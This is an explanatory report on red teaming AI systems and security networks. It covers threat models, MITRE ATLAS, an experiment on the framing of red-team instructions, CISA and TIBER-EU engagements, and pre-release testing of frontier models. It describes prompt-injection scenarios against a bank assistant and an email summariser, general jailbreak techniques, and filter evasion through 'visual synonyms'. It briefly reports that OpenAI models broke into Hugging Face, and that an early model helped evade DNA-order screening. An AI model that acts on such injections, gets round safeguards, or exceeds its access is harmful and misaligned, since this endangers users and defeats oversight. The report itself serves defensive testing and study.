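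Red teamers met resistance partly because they usually arrived after developers had finished the software, sometimes just before release, when a serious finding would be expensive to fix. One participant said that on the fifth day of testing his boss hinted that the team should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later. Another participant's team, testing a weather prediction system, got in through a backdoor and paused the sensors that fed the AI. The leadership was furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

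Both men were outsourced red teamers, so working outside the developer gave them little protection. The red team was also often the weaker side. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

The researchers use "mediocracy" to mean doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. The outside expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat those words. An engineer at an online shopping company said the aim was to be the second least compliant company in the industry, because regulators would go after the worst.

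The study's finding on inertia is that closeness to developers narrows the search for flaws. One participant said that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look along the same lines. That is plausible, but he was a university researcher, so his comment is weak evidence about how employees think. The sample was also young, with an average age of 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The study shows that this kind of pressure exists, but it can't show how common it is, in China or elsewhere.

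### Researchers with no contract

Researchers who test a public chatbot without permission choose their own targets and write their own reports, but their access and protection are weak. Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026), and they can withdraw that access.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading companies' terms of service banned outside tests for most sensitive flaws. Some companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or appeal. They also report that researchers delay their work, pick milder subjects, or tell only a few friends what they found. These effects are plausible, though the evidence for them comes from informal talks among colleagues. Official access programmes don't solve the problem, because people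 with contacts at the company seem to get in more easily.

Longpre and colleagues propose a legal safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy, and a technical one, in which it promises not to suspend the researcher's account. One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could vouch for people, or that companies could at least offer a proper appeal after a suspension.

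Security researchers already have some protection. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors shouldn't charge people for good-faith security research. But its definition of that research covers security flaws, and testing whether a chatbot will write hate speech may not count. The safe-harbour proposal would extend similar protection to tests for any model behaviour that the company's own policy forbids.

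*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) supports a similar safe harbour for researchers who disclose responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Even without a law, companies can publish testing permissions and promise not to retaliate.

A protected researcher also needs somewhere to send a finding. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells those who can fix a weakness before telling the public. *FLARE-AI* (2026) draws on three decades of this practice in computer security and cites evidence that outsiders' reports speed up companies' fixes. Disclosure is more complicated for AI because one jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so Majumdar and colleagues propose coordination centres that would forward each report to everyone affected. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to every report tagged with its Llama 3.3 model.

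### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires adversarial testing only for the most powerful general-purpose models, which it classes as carrying systemic risk. Since August 2025, their providers have had to run and document such tests to find and reduce those risks. The Act allows a provider's own staff to run the tests.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes further. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Exceptions apply, for example, when a model is no riskier than one already assessed, or when the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The code also contains a limited safe harbour, in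 which signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent evaluators who test released models within set limits and follow the company's disclosure procedure.

As of December 2026, European rules address access and protection to some extent but leave the appointment to the company. In the US, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must be financially independent of the developer, which is awkward when the developer also pays the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues propose ending this financial dependence by paying evaluators from a common fund.

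### The case for insiders

Defenders of in-house teams reply that insiders know the system better and can see more of it. Insiders can test a model before anyone outside knows about it, and they don't have to spend the first week learning how the system works. Outsiders often get very little time, and the OpenAI investigation shows how much they can miss without access to the model or its infrastructure.

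The evidence supports giving red teams access more than it supports using insiders. METR's employee found vulnerabilities at Anthropic that the company's own staff had missed, after getting nearly the same access as they had. The US Navy's submarine programme combined deep access with an outside reporting line for decades. Outsiders have also found a lot without special access. Longpre and colleagues list attacks in languages with little text online, and ways of removing a model's safeguards through the developer's own customisation service. Even Siva Kumar, who works on Microsoft's in-house team, argues that no single internal team can cover every language, region and specialism.

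None of these cases compares an inside team with an outside team on the same system, which would be the best test. For now, the most promising arrangement is an outsider with an insider's access and the right to publish. But the pool of qualified evaluators is small, and Kalkar and colleagues warn that many share friends, professional networks and ideas about risk with the staff of the companies they assess. A check of contracts, budgets and access rights wouldn't reveal this.

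## The brief: which adversary the team plays and what it is told to look for

Before a red team attacks a system, someone has to write a threat model, which states which adversary the team will play, what that adversary wants, and what access and resources it has. CSET calls the threat model the core design feature of an AI red-team exercise because it determines which tests are in scope and what counts as a harmful result.

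CSET illustrates this with a bank that hires a red team to test its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it might give the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears that someone will talk an employee into opening the vault, it might provide personnel files instead, since lockpicks would only make the staff suspicious. In either case, if the vault stays shut, the bank has evidence about only the kind of thief it tested for, and it may feel safer than it is if it tested for the wrong kind.

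Testing tools can narrow a test without anyone deciding to. CSET examined 23 tools for AI red teaming and related work, and argues that every tool has a threat model built in. NVIDIA's Garak, for example, runs a fixed set of inputs focused on prompt injection. A tool that tries to trick an office assistant into emailing secrets to an attacker won't show whether the same assistant might damage the company's systems on its own while an honest employee is using it.

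### How a security red team picks its attacker

Security red teams usually start from threat intelligence, which is what investigators have learned about real attackers from earlier break-ins, an organisation's own logs and other organisations' reports. According to Sinha and colleagues, the team uses this to profile the goals, resources and methods of a particular or typical attacker, and then acts as that attacker would. No team has time to try everything, so it looks for the weaknesses a real attacker is most likely to use. Eligible Receiver 97 used a simple profile of hostile states' hackers with shop-bought equipment.

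A hospital, for instance, might read that a criminal gang has been getting into other hospitals through out-of-date remote-access software, copying patient records and demanding money. The hospital's brief would give the red team the gang's goal (the records), its starting point (the internet, with no inside help) and its methods. If the team reached the records, the gang probably could too. But the hospital wouldn't learn much about what a dishonest nurse could do.

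Security teams can describe the methods using ATT&CK, a catalogue that the US nonprofit MITRE maintains. MITRE (2026) says it draws on real-world observations of adversaries' tactics and techniques and gives defenders a common language. A tactic is a stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance, and a technique is a way of getting through that stage, such as scanning a network for open services. If a report on the gang and the hospital's brief use the same labels, the hospital can check whether its alarms respond to each technique listed.

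MITRE keeps adding to its catalogue of observed attacks, though any such catalogue will always lag behind new ones. The October release in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) covers attacks on American water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. It also adds techniques in which attackers target or use AI.

### Who an AI red team can play

An AI red team has a wider choice of parts:

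- an outside intruder, who has no account and attacks the servers, software or staff around the model
- a malicious user, who has the same access as any customer and wants forbidden answers or actions
- a third party, who never logs in but plants instructions in something the model will read
- an insider, such as an employee who can change the system's data or settings
- an ordinary user, who means no harm and runs into a failure by accident

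Ordinary users aren't adversaries. But most AI safety research assumes hostile intent, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Microsoft's team. The team thinks harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user gets it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose. That seems right, since the attacker was looking for the content and the innocent user may have no reason to distrust it.

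In some tests the model itself is the possible adversary. Testers may put it in a situation where it could do damage and watch what it does, or they may act out what a misaligned model would try and see whether the safeguards catch it. Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that misaligned systems appeared to pose very little risk, or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios. OpenAI models later broke into Hugging Face, so that is no longer a good reason to leave this role out of a brief.

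### Microsoft's ontology and MITRE ATLAS

Microsoft's red team wanted one format that would fit both a scammer and a person in distress. Its answer in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* is an "ontology", which here means a fixed list of things to record about each attack or failure:

- System: the model or product under test
- Actor: the person the team is playing, hostile or not
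- Tactics, techniques and procedures: the stages, the methods, and the exact steps for repeating them
- Weakness: the flaw that makes the attack or failure possible
- Impact: the harm that follows

The team's example is an assistant that summarises a user's email (the system). A scammer (the actor) sends the user a message with hidden text that tells the assistant to show a malicious link. The technique is prompt injection, and the weakness is that models struggle to tell instructions from data. The impact depends on the link, which might steal the user's data or install malware.

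Microsoft's team recommends starting with the impact, although it comes last in the list. The testers pick a harm that would matter and work backwards to the ways someone could cause it. The same model can do far more damage when it summarises patient records than when it helps with short stories. The model's abilities also affect which attacks are worth trying. Some attackers hide a request in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, but there is little point in testing this on a model too small to decode it.

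The ontology fits attacks better than accidents. Microsoft's team lists "Defense Evasion" among the tactics in its record of the test with a distressed user, though someone asking for help isn't trying to evade anything. The ontology also has no separate entry for the actor's skill, time or money, which a good security profile would include. Some of Microsoft's published cases describe the actor only as an "adversarial user", which could mean a teenager or an intelligence agency.

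The team takes its labels for tactics and techniques from ATT&CK and from MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a companion catalogue for attacks on AI. The catalogue dates from 2020, and its name stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. In one of its tactics, "AI Model Access", the adversary tries to get some level of access to a model, which for a public chatbot may only require signing up.

ATLAS has grown quickly. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The training company EC-Council gives a more recent count of 170 techniques and 57 case studies, although the 170 may include subtypes that MITRE counted separately.

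MITRE also grades each technique in ATLAS by how much evidence shows that it works. "Feasible", for example, means that someone has shown it to work in a research or academic setting. Cunningham (2026) reports that users can now filter the catalogue by these grades. A team copying known criminals can leave out techniques that have only worked in research, while a team looking for the next kind of attack would want to keep them.

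ATLAS can also help a team decide what to test first. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), part of MITRE, used it to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can act without constant human supervision. The researchers were looking for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one may stop many attacks.

### One bank assistant, four briefs

Suppose a bank adds an AI assistant to its app. The assistant can look up a customer's transactions, answer questions from the bank's help pages, and prepare payments for the customer to approve. Here are four briefs for testing it, each with an invented finding.

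| Role | Aim and access | What the red team does | What it might find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious customer | Wants other people's account details; has an ordinary account | Asks for a stranger's transactions, poses as bank staff, tries jailbreaks | The look-up tool accepts any account number |
| Fraudster outside the bank | Wants a victim's savings; can send the victim one cent with a message attached | Puts instructions in the message, then logs in as the victim and asks about recent payments | The assistant shows a fake security warning with the fraudster's phone number |
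| Dishonest employee | Wants to defraud many customers; can edit the help pages | Changes the bank's phone number on a help page and waits | The assistant passes on the new number, and nobody notices the edit |
| Ordinary customer short of money | Wants to know what happens after a missed loan payment; has an ordinary account | Asks in many wordings and languages, while lending staff check the answers | The assistant wrongly says that there is no charge |

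A team could play the malicious customer for a month and correctly report that it never saw anyone else's account, but the bank would still know nothing about the loan advice. A team that found the bad loan advice might never think of putting instructions in a one-cent payment.

The briefs also call for different testers. Those asking the loan questions need to know the lending rules but don't need hacking skills. CSET describes a similar case, in which a general chatbot gives false legal advice and a user who relies on it in court faces a fine. The dishonest employee brief is the closest of the four to ordinary security red teaming, because it partly tests whether anyone notices. The bank would have to run that test on a page that real customers can't see.

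If the bank could afford only one brief, a security team would probably look at the fraud the bank already suffers. MITRE's Fight Fraud Framework would help, since Cunningham describes it as a model of fraudsters' tactics and techniques. But it wouldn't help with the customer who is short of money, because threat intelligence covers only people who pose a threat. For that customer, the nearest equivalent is probably the bank's own file of complaints.

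### Briefs that name no adversary

Many jailbreak studies skip all of this and report only how often a model complied with a list of forbidden requests. Sinha and colleagues collect several criticisms of these studies: they often leave the threat model unstated, they put small gains in attack success rate ahead of the resulting harm, and they don't consider whether someone could find the same material with a web search. Majumdar and colleagues similarly complain that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models, when red teaming was originally meant to be an exercise in critical thinking.

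The web-search objection is strong when a jailbreak produces only a piece of text. If a poisoner could find the same recipe online in two minutes, the jailbreak has helped him very little. A brief could include a comparison in which another tester gets a search engine and the same amount of time. The objection is weaker when a model can answer follow-up questions or correct the poisoner's mistakes, and it hardly applies to an agent that sends emails or moves money. It doesn't apply to the distressed user either, since the harm there comes from what the chatbot tells them.

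The main defence of looser briefs is that nobody can profile an attacker who doesn't exist yet. Sinha and colleagues accept speculative threat models, especially in research, provided they are thorough and realistic.

Microsoft's team did some exploratory work of this kind when it suspected that newer models might be more persuasive than earlier chatbots. It jailbroke a newer model, told it about persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech software so that it could try to scam people aloud. Existing safety benchmarks are little help with a new harm like this, because they measure harms that people already recognise. The team still recorded an actor (a scammer) and an impact (a victim who might lose money or have their identity stolen). Exploratory work needs freedom over methods, but that doesn't justify leaving the adversary unnamed.

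### What changes when only the instructions change

Experiments can help determine how tightly to write a brief. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) offered a list of questions for people designing an exercise. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) tested how much the instructions alone affect the result.

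A review of 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 carried out by people and 190 automated, found that the instructions varied in 13 ways, including length, how precisely they named the risk, and whether they gave examples or defined harm. Some were a single line and others ran to more than 500 words. Instructions for people often limited what they could do, while those for AI attackers often told the model to ignore ethical limits. Two teams could therefore test the same chatbot for the same harm using briefs that have almost nothing in common.

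The researchers used five real briefs written for people in the experiment, from Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK's AISI. Anthropic's brief told testers to "make the AI behave badly" and suggested topics, while Meta's defined hate speech, personal attacks and profanity.

A small language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then rewrote each of the five briefs for three kinds of harm, at three levels of detail. The harms were physical harm, psychological harm, and harm to autonomy, meaning people's control over their own decisions and work. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest added step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin. This gave 45 versions, which the researchers call frames.

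The same small model played the red team and wrote 100 attack prompts from each frame. These didn't work as written, so the researchers refined them over several rounds with an existing method called PAIR. They aimed every prompt at five models whose weights anyone can download. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

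| Feature of the brief | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, narrow 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The small recovery for narrow briefs came entirely from psychological harm, where the success rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. For physical harm and autonomy, success fell at each step as the brief became more precise. Refusals triggered by naming a severe harm such as ricin, which Feffer and colleagues suggest as the cause, can't fully explain the decline. On GLM-5.2, the target where the effect was clearest, success had already dropped from 13.9% to 5.1% when the brief narrowed to loss of life, before any mention of ricin.

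They also suggest that medium-length briefs may have done worst because they restrict the attacker without giving it enough to work with. Examples give the attacker something to imitate, whereas a formal definition may prompt a refusal. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

Among the five open models, the kind of harm named in the brief mattered nearly as much as the choice of target. Changing the harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and changing the target by a factor of 1.31. When the researchers added an unnamed proprietary model from a leading company, the typical difference between targets rose to a factor of almost six. Length was the strongest predictor in the main experiment, but it made no detectable difference to attacks on the proprietary model alone.

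The results for examples and definitions are less certain than they look in the table. Only two of the five original briefs had examples, and only two had definitions, so something else about those briefs may explain the difference. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a stronger attacker, neither effect was clearly distinguishable from chance until they dropped the statistical adjustment for differences between the original briefs. The broad and narrow versions of a brief also sometimes covered different topics. The broad autonomy brief was about people's control over their decisions and work, but the narrower ones were about copyright, and the narrowest asked for a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*.

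A higher success rate also doesn't make a brief better. A red team that may choose any physical harm can pick an easy one, and the score doesn't account for how serious the harm is. One attack printed in the paper, written from a short brief on copyright, was a request for an original game concept in the style of *Cyberpunk 2077* "without being a direct copy", which few people would call dangerous. The researchers also didn't check whether the successful answers could be found with a web search.

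The biggest limit is that no people took part. A human tester can ask what an instruction means, ignore a bad hint, or use experience that isn't in the brief. Gray Swan's original brief was for security professionals attacking computer systems, so a small model that could only write chat prompts could hardly have used it as intended. The researchers say simulations can't replace studies with people, and they hope their work will encourage such studies. They also asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, got no reply, and did not attack those models.

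Feffer and colleagues recommend that red teams publish their instructions along with their results, or at least describe them if the exact wording could help an attacker. This is good advice even if none of the percentages apply to human testers. When a company reports that its red team found few problems with self-harm, a reader needs to know whether anyone told the team to look for them.

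## How a security red-team engagement runs

A security red-team engagement has several phases, and the defenders usually don't know about it until near the end. In 2023 CISA ran one lasting about eight months against an unnamed large civilian organisation in the US federal government. For the first five months, CISA's team imitated hackers working for a foreign state, and for the other three it worked openly with the defenders. CISA published an account in July 2024 so that other organisations could learn from it.

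CISA's account describes the attack in detail but contains little about the paperwork. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the European Central Bank's handbook for red-team tests of banks and other financial firms, sets out the paperwork. The table combines the two sources.

| Phase | What goes in | What comes out | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The organisation's most important systems, legal advice, a risk assessment | Rules of engagement and a white team | Scope, objectives, forbidden methods |
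| Reconnaissance | Threat intelligence and public information | Possible ways in | What the team found and where |
| First foothold | An approved attack plan | Control of one account or machine | Time, method and machine |
| Movement | The access gained so far | The objective, or a defence that held | Every step, including failures and any help |
| Detection | The defenders' usual alarms and logs | A response, or none | What the defenders saw and did |
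| End of secrecy | A decision to tell the defenders | Defenders who can look for traces of the attack | A red-team report, then a blue-team report |
| Replay | Both reports | An agreed account of the attack | Lessons and planned repairs |

### Rules of engagement and the white team

Breaking into someone else's computers is normally a crime, so the red team needs permission first. The rules of engagement set out what it may attack and how. Sinha and colleagues write that the rules also cover legal protection for the testers and who may disclose or publish the findings, and when. The organisation must give the team clear goals, and the team must stay within the limits even if it sees an easier way in.

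Some limits make the test less realistic. The ECB wants contracts to forbid testers from destroying equipment without authorisation, attacking systems outside the scope, or blackmailing, threatening or bribing staff. These rules are sensible, but they mean a test can't show whether an employee would take a bribe.

US law lets CISA look for weaknesses in federal systems with or without the permission of the agency that runs them, whereas a private red team needs its client's consent. CISA still had contacts inside the organisation, whom it calls trusted agents, and they did part of a white team's job.

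The ECB calls the white team a "control team". Its members must be senior enough to make decisions about risk, and some of them should be among the people who receive serious security alerts. If a defender is about to report the fake attack to the police, the white team can step in. It can also pause or stop the test if a system might be damaged.

Hardly anyone else should know about the test. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs these tests in the EU, explains that security staff who knew would probably be more alert than usual, which would change the result.

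### Reconnaissance and the first foothold

CISA's team began by examining the organisation from outside. It found a public web server with a known flaw that the organisation had failed to patch for three months. The team used the flaw to enter one part of the network and eventually took full control of that part, but it didn't have the passwords to get from there into the main office network.

Meanwhile, the team collected employees' names and job titles and worked out their email addresses. It sent deceptive emails to several people who regularly dealt with the public. One of them was fooled, which gave the team control of a workstation on the office network.

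Unlike a real spy, the team promptly told the trusted agents about the unpatched server, because other attackers could have used the same flaw. A ready-made exploit for it became public about two weeks after the team got in. The organisation took more than two weeks to install the patch. It also didn't investigate the affected servers properly, so the warning didn't end the exercise.

### Movement towards an objective

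The team aimed to control the organisation's domain, the central system that manages who can log in to what, and to find routes into other networks. It searched shared folders from the workstation and found a file of passwords left by a former employee. Two of the accounts had broad permissions, and nobody had changed their passwords for more than eight years.

The team used these accounts to move between machines until it controlled the whole domain. It reached several of the organisation's most sensitive servers, which had no noticeable extra protection. It then followed the organisation's links to other government bodies and got into a partner's network. CISA says ordinary assessments and audits rarely test such routes, partly because the routes cross legal and ownership boundaries.

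In tests under the ECB's framework, the red team's objectives are called flags, such as the ability to change payment records. If the red team gets stuck, the white team can give it a "leg-up", such as a login to the internal network, so that it can test the inner defences even though the outer ones held. The white team shouldn't hand over the flag or switch off security controls, and someone has to record the help. Otherwise the final report would make the bank look easier to break into than it was.

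A red team should also record the attacks that failed. In a 2022 assessment of a large critical infrastructure organisation, requests for a second proof of identity kept CISA's team out of one sensitive business system. The team had a workable plan for getting into another but ran out of time.

### What the defenders noticed

According to CISA's summary of the 2023 assessment, the network defenders didn't detect the team during the covert phase, but security software did catch several of the team's tools, including the file it used in the deceptive email. Staff didn't always check the alerts. One afternoon, a bug in another tool produced 8 gigabytes of network traffic, and the organisation's monitoring didn't flag it as unusual.

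Some system administrators noticed odd activity and spent weeks investigating it, but they didn't tell the security operations centre, which was responsible for watching for attacks. The red team could see the administrators searching, so it reinstalled its software somewhere else. Different parts of the organisation had evidence of the break-in, but nobody combined it.

After reaching its first objectives, the team tried to attract attention by imitating a wider range of attackers, many of them less skilled. Five months into the engagement, the security centre still didn't seem to be investigating. The defenders in the 2022 assessment also missed the whole attack, including the team's attempts to provoke a response, although CISA considered that organisation's security mature.

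According to CISA, one reason the 2023 red team got past nearly all of the defenders' detection rules was that its methods differed from those of the internal red teams they were used to catching. An organisation that always hires the same red team may therefore be training its defenders to catch that team.

These assessments show that good security tools and a mature programme aren't enough if nobody follows up the alerts. CISA chose which assessments to publish, so they can't show how often defenders miss a red team.

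### The end of secrecy and the replay

After five months, CISA's team told the security centre what it had been doing and began holding weekly discussions with the defenders and other technical staff. It didn't give them a list of the machines and files it had used, because it wanted them to develop and test their own ways of finding an intruder.

The defenders ran into several problems. The organisation kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days, and analysts trusted file dates that the red team had changed. Staff also discussed investigations through accounts on the network that the red team controlled. CISA reported that by the end, the defenders responded faster to known methods and had found activity they had previously missed.

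CISA recommended several layers of defence, better logs, and stronger barriers between parts of the network. It told defenders to learn what normal activity looks like and investigate departures from it, because searching only for known attack tools will miss new ones. It also advised staff to discuss a suspected break-in on a channel the intruder can't read. It asked software makers to remove default passwords and stop charging extra for security logs.

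Joint work of this kind is called purple teaming, because it mixes red and blue. The ECB's framework separates it from the replay, in which the two teams go through the attack step by step and compare what the red team did with what the blue team saw. Suppose the red team recorded that it copied a password file at 10:14. The blue team might find no trace of this, which calls for better monitoring, or it might find an alert that nobody opened, which calls for someone to read the alerts.

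In purple teaming, the red and blue teams then work through other routes the attackers could have taken and attacks they had no time to finish. They may talk these through or try them on live systems. This improves defences quickly, because the blue team can change an alarm and ask the red team to try again. But it is a poor test of whether the defenders would have noticed the attack unprompted, so it normally comes after the secret part of the engagement.

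It can also start earlier as a last resort, if a test can't otherwise continue. In one version, "catch-and-release", the defenders catch the testers and then let them carry on.

Finally, the red team has to remove its own tools. In another assessment, CISA's team got into a critical infrastructure organisation through a tool left behind by an earlier security assessment. WaterISAC, a group that shares security information among water utilities, summarises CISA's assessment in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024).

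### Threat-led tests of European banks

The EU requires its most important banks to go through exercises like this. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, they must normally undergo "threat-led penetration testing" at least every three years. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains how the largest banks should comply. Similar rules cover other firms that matter to the financial system, such as large payment companies, stock exchanges and insurers.

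Despite their name, these tests are red-team exercises rather than ordinary penetration tests. DORA and the Commission's regulation are binding. TIBER-EU, which the ECB first published in 2018, gives detailed guidance on carrying out the tests.

| Stage | Time | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Up to 6 months | Project charter and a scope approved by the bank's management body |
| Threat intelligence | About 4 weeks | Report on likely attackers, with at least three scenarios |
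| Attack planning | 2 to 3 weeks | Red-team test plan |
| Active testing | At least 12 weeks | Progress reports at least weekly |
| Replay and purple teaming | Up to 10 weeks after active testing | Red-team report (within 4 weeks) and blue-team report |
| Closing | Up to 8 weeks after the authority confirms that both reports are complete | Summary report and remediation plan, followed by an attestation |

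A test that used all the time allowed would take more than a year, though the attack itself might last only three months. The ECB accepts that real attackers may spend months preparing, which is one reason testers get inside information and leg-ups.

Together, the scenarios must cover service outages, data tampering and leaked secrets. At most one may involve a speculative future threat. This is a reasonable compromise because it leaves room for new kinds of attack without letting a bank test only against hypothetical ones.

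The regulation also sets minimum qualifications. An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two other testers with two years each. The testers must provide five references and carry insurance against misconduct and negligence. A separate outside team supplies the threat intelligence. Its manager needs five years' experience in that field, and at least one other member needs two years.

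A bank may hire people who fall short of these standards only in exceptional circumstances, and must then take steps to reduce the extra risk. Some firms may use their own employees as testers if the authority agrees, but the ECB says significant banks may not.

The authority assigns a test manager to follow each test from start to finish. Once the attack plan is approved, both the head of the bank's white team and the authority's test managers must agree to changes to its scope or flags. This makes it harder for a sponsor to change the rules midway, as happened in Millennium Challenge 2002.

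The closing documents set out which attacks worked, what the defenders detected, what caused each failure, and who is responsible for fixing it. A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS*, a law firm's summary, reports that the 2025 update made purple teaming mandatory. The attestation confirms that the bank ran the test properly. The test has no pass or fail result, so a bank could receive an attestation even if the red team captured every flag.

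### What AI exercises usually lack

AI exercises most often lack two features of the CISA assessment: defenders who don't know they are being tested, and an agreed objective beyond the first successful attack.

Secrecy matters less when the target is only a model. A filter that blocks certain words works the same way whether or not its makers know about the test. But the staff who review suspicious accounts at an AI company can miss an alert, just as the government organisation's defenders did. If they know a red team is at work that week, they will probably look more watchful in the exercise than they usually are.

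Many jailbreak studies stop when the model gives a forbidden answer and have no further objective. This is a problem mainly in tests of products and agents. If CISA's team had stopped at its first break-in, it would have reported an unpatched server and missed the old passwords, the unread alerts and the route into a partner's network. Security teams agree on their objective before the attack, in what they call the pre-engagement stage. In a review cited by Sinha and colleagues, none of the AI red-teaming papers reported such a stage, although companies may plan this way without publishing it.

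The first break would be getting the bank assistant to show a customer a fake security warning. A fuller objective would be to move money out of a test customer's account while the bank's payment checks and fraud staff worked as usual. The test with the customer who is short of money needs no further objective, because the wrong answer about the loan is already the harm.

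## How an AI red-team exercise runs

An AI red-team exercise can take less than three weeks. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, describes one in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the unreleased model on 26 October 2026. The team sent preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions of the model on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. By comparison, the secret phase of CISA's exercise alone lasted five months.

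*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) divides an exercise into four steps. First, the company chooses testers to suit the questions it wants answered. It then decides which version of the model they will get. Next, it gives them a way to use the model, instructions, and a format for their notes. Finally, it sorts the results and builds tests from them.

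### Which version to test

The same model can look safe or dangerous depending on how much of the finished product is tested with it. Ahmad and colleagues compare four kinds of access.

| Version | What testers can learn | What they will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the model can do, including new kinds of harm | Whether the planned safeguards work; the model may also be awkward to use and underperform |
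| Unreleased model with some safeguards, such as training to refuse | Whether the refusals hold | How safe the finished product will be |
| Unreleased model with refusals and filters | Whether these layers work together | Whether the company would notice an attacker and close the account |
| Released product | How everything works together, including account bans | Problems that the company could have fixed before release |

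Anthropic sells two of these versions under different names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), both are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable because it has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos.

The choice between them can greatly change a result. When the filters on Fable 5, an earlier version, detected a hacking task, they passed it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore found that Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, although Mythos 5 was far ahead of both. A red team that had only Fable would have underestimated what an attacker could do after getting past the filters, while one that had only Mythos would have overestimated what an ordinary customer could do.

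Government testers often want to test models without their safeguards. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute turned off the safeguards against hacking and had the models attack a simulated company network whose designers hadn't planted a way in. Both models solved the challenge, but the institute warns that its results don't describe the public product.

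SecureBio made its most important finding because it had several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra to test. In one test, it asked models to help get dangerous DNA orders past the checks that DNA manufacturers run. With the biology filters off, an early version of Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. The versions with full safeguards also refused every request, so a test of the product alone would have missed this weakness. It still mattered, because an attacker might jailbreak the filters and OpenAI might turn them off for trusted customers. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

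Customers of the same product don't all get the same behaviour. OpenAI set GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of hacking requests from accounts that it considers high-risk. A red team therefore has to decide what sort of account its attacker would have. A new account with no history and an account with weeks of questions about malware could get different answers to the same question.

### Recruiting and equipping the testers

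OpenAI's staff usually choose the areas to test, because they have seen the early results and know what the developers expect the model to be good at. The outside testers then narrow or widen those areas. Ahmad and colleagues recommend starting each area with a question about who or what might cause harm, and to whom.

The answers determine whom to recruit. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the risk that a model might act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it focused more on misleading pictures and biased depictions of people. Age, gender, location and language can matter as much as profession. A British chemist may know whether a chemical recipe would work but not whether a joke about a Kenyan election is likely to start a fight.

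The way testers reach the model also affects what they find. An API lets them send thousands of prompts from their own programs. The ordinary app shows them what customers will see and encourages them to explore. OpenAI has used a purpose-built interface that shows several answers side by side, which makes comparison quicker but pushes testers towards a particular task.

The company can give open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks, or specify the harms and the adversary when it wants to check known ones. Experiments by Feffer and colleagues suggest that small differences in those instructions may change the results.

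Testers also have to accept conditions on what is published. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said results from the red-teaming period were confidential or needed its approval before publication. It also had the final say over what went into its system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. SecureBio says it kept control of its own methods, and it published a summary and a full technical report about two weeks after the model came out.

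Ahmad and colleagues worry that early access gives testers with research or business interests a head start on everyone else. This is hard to avoid, since the people best able to test a model's knowledge of chemistry are often those who most want to use it in their work.

### Probing the system

The main kinds of attack are easy to describe in general terms:

- rewording a forbidden request, or presenting it as fiction or a game
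- changing its form, for example by encoding it, translating it or putting it in an image
- starting with harmless questions and getting closer to the forbidden one over a long conversation
- using prompt injection, for example through a document or web page
- having a program search for strings of characters that make the model comply, even if they look like nonsense to a person

Some attacks need very little skill. Testers of OpenAI's image generators found "visual synonyms", descriptions that avoid the forbidden words but produce much the same picture. The filters screened for sexual content but did not block these descriptions.

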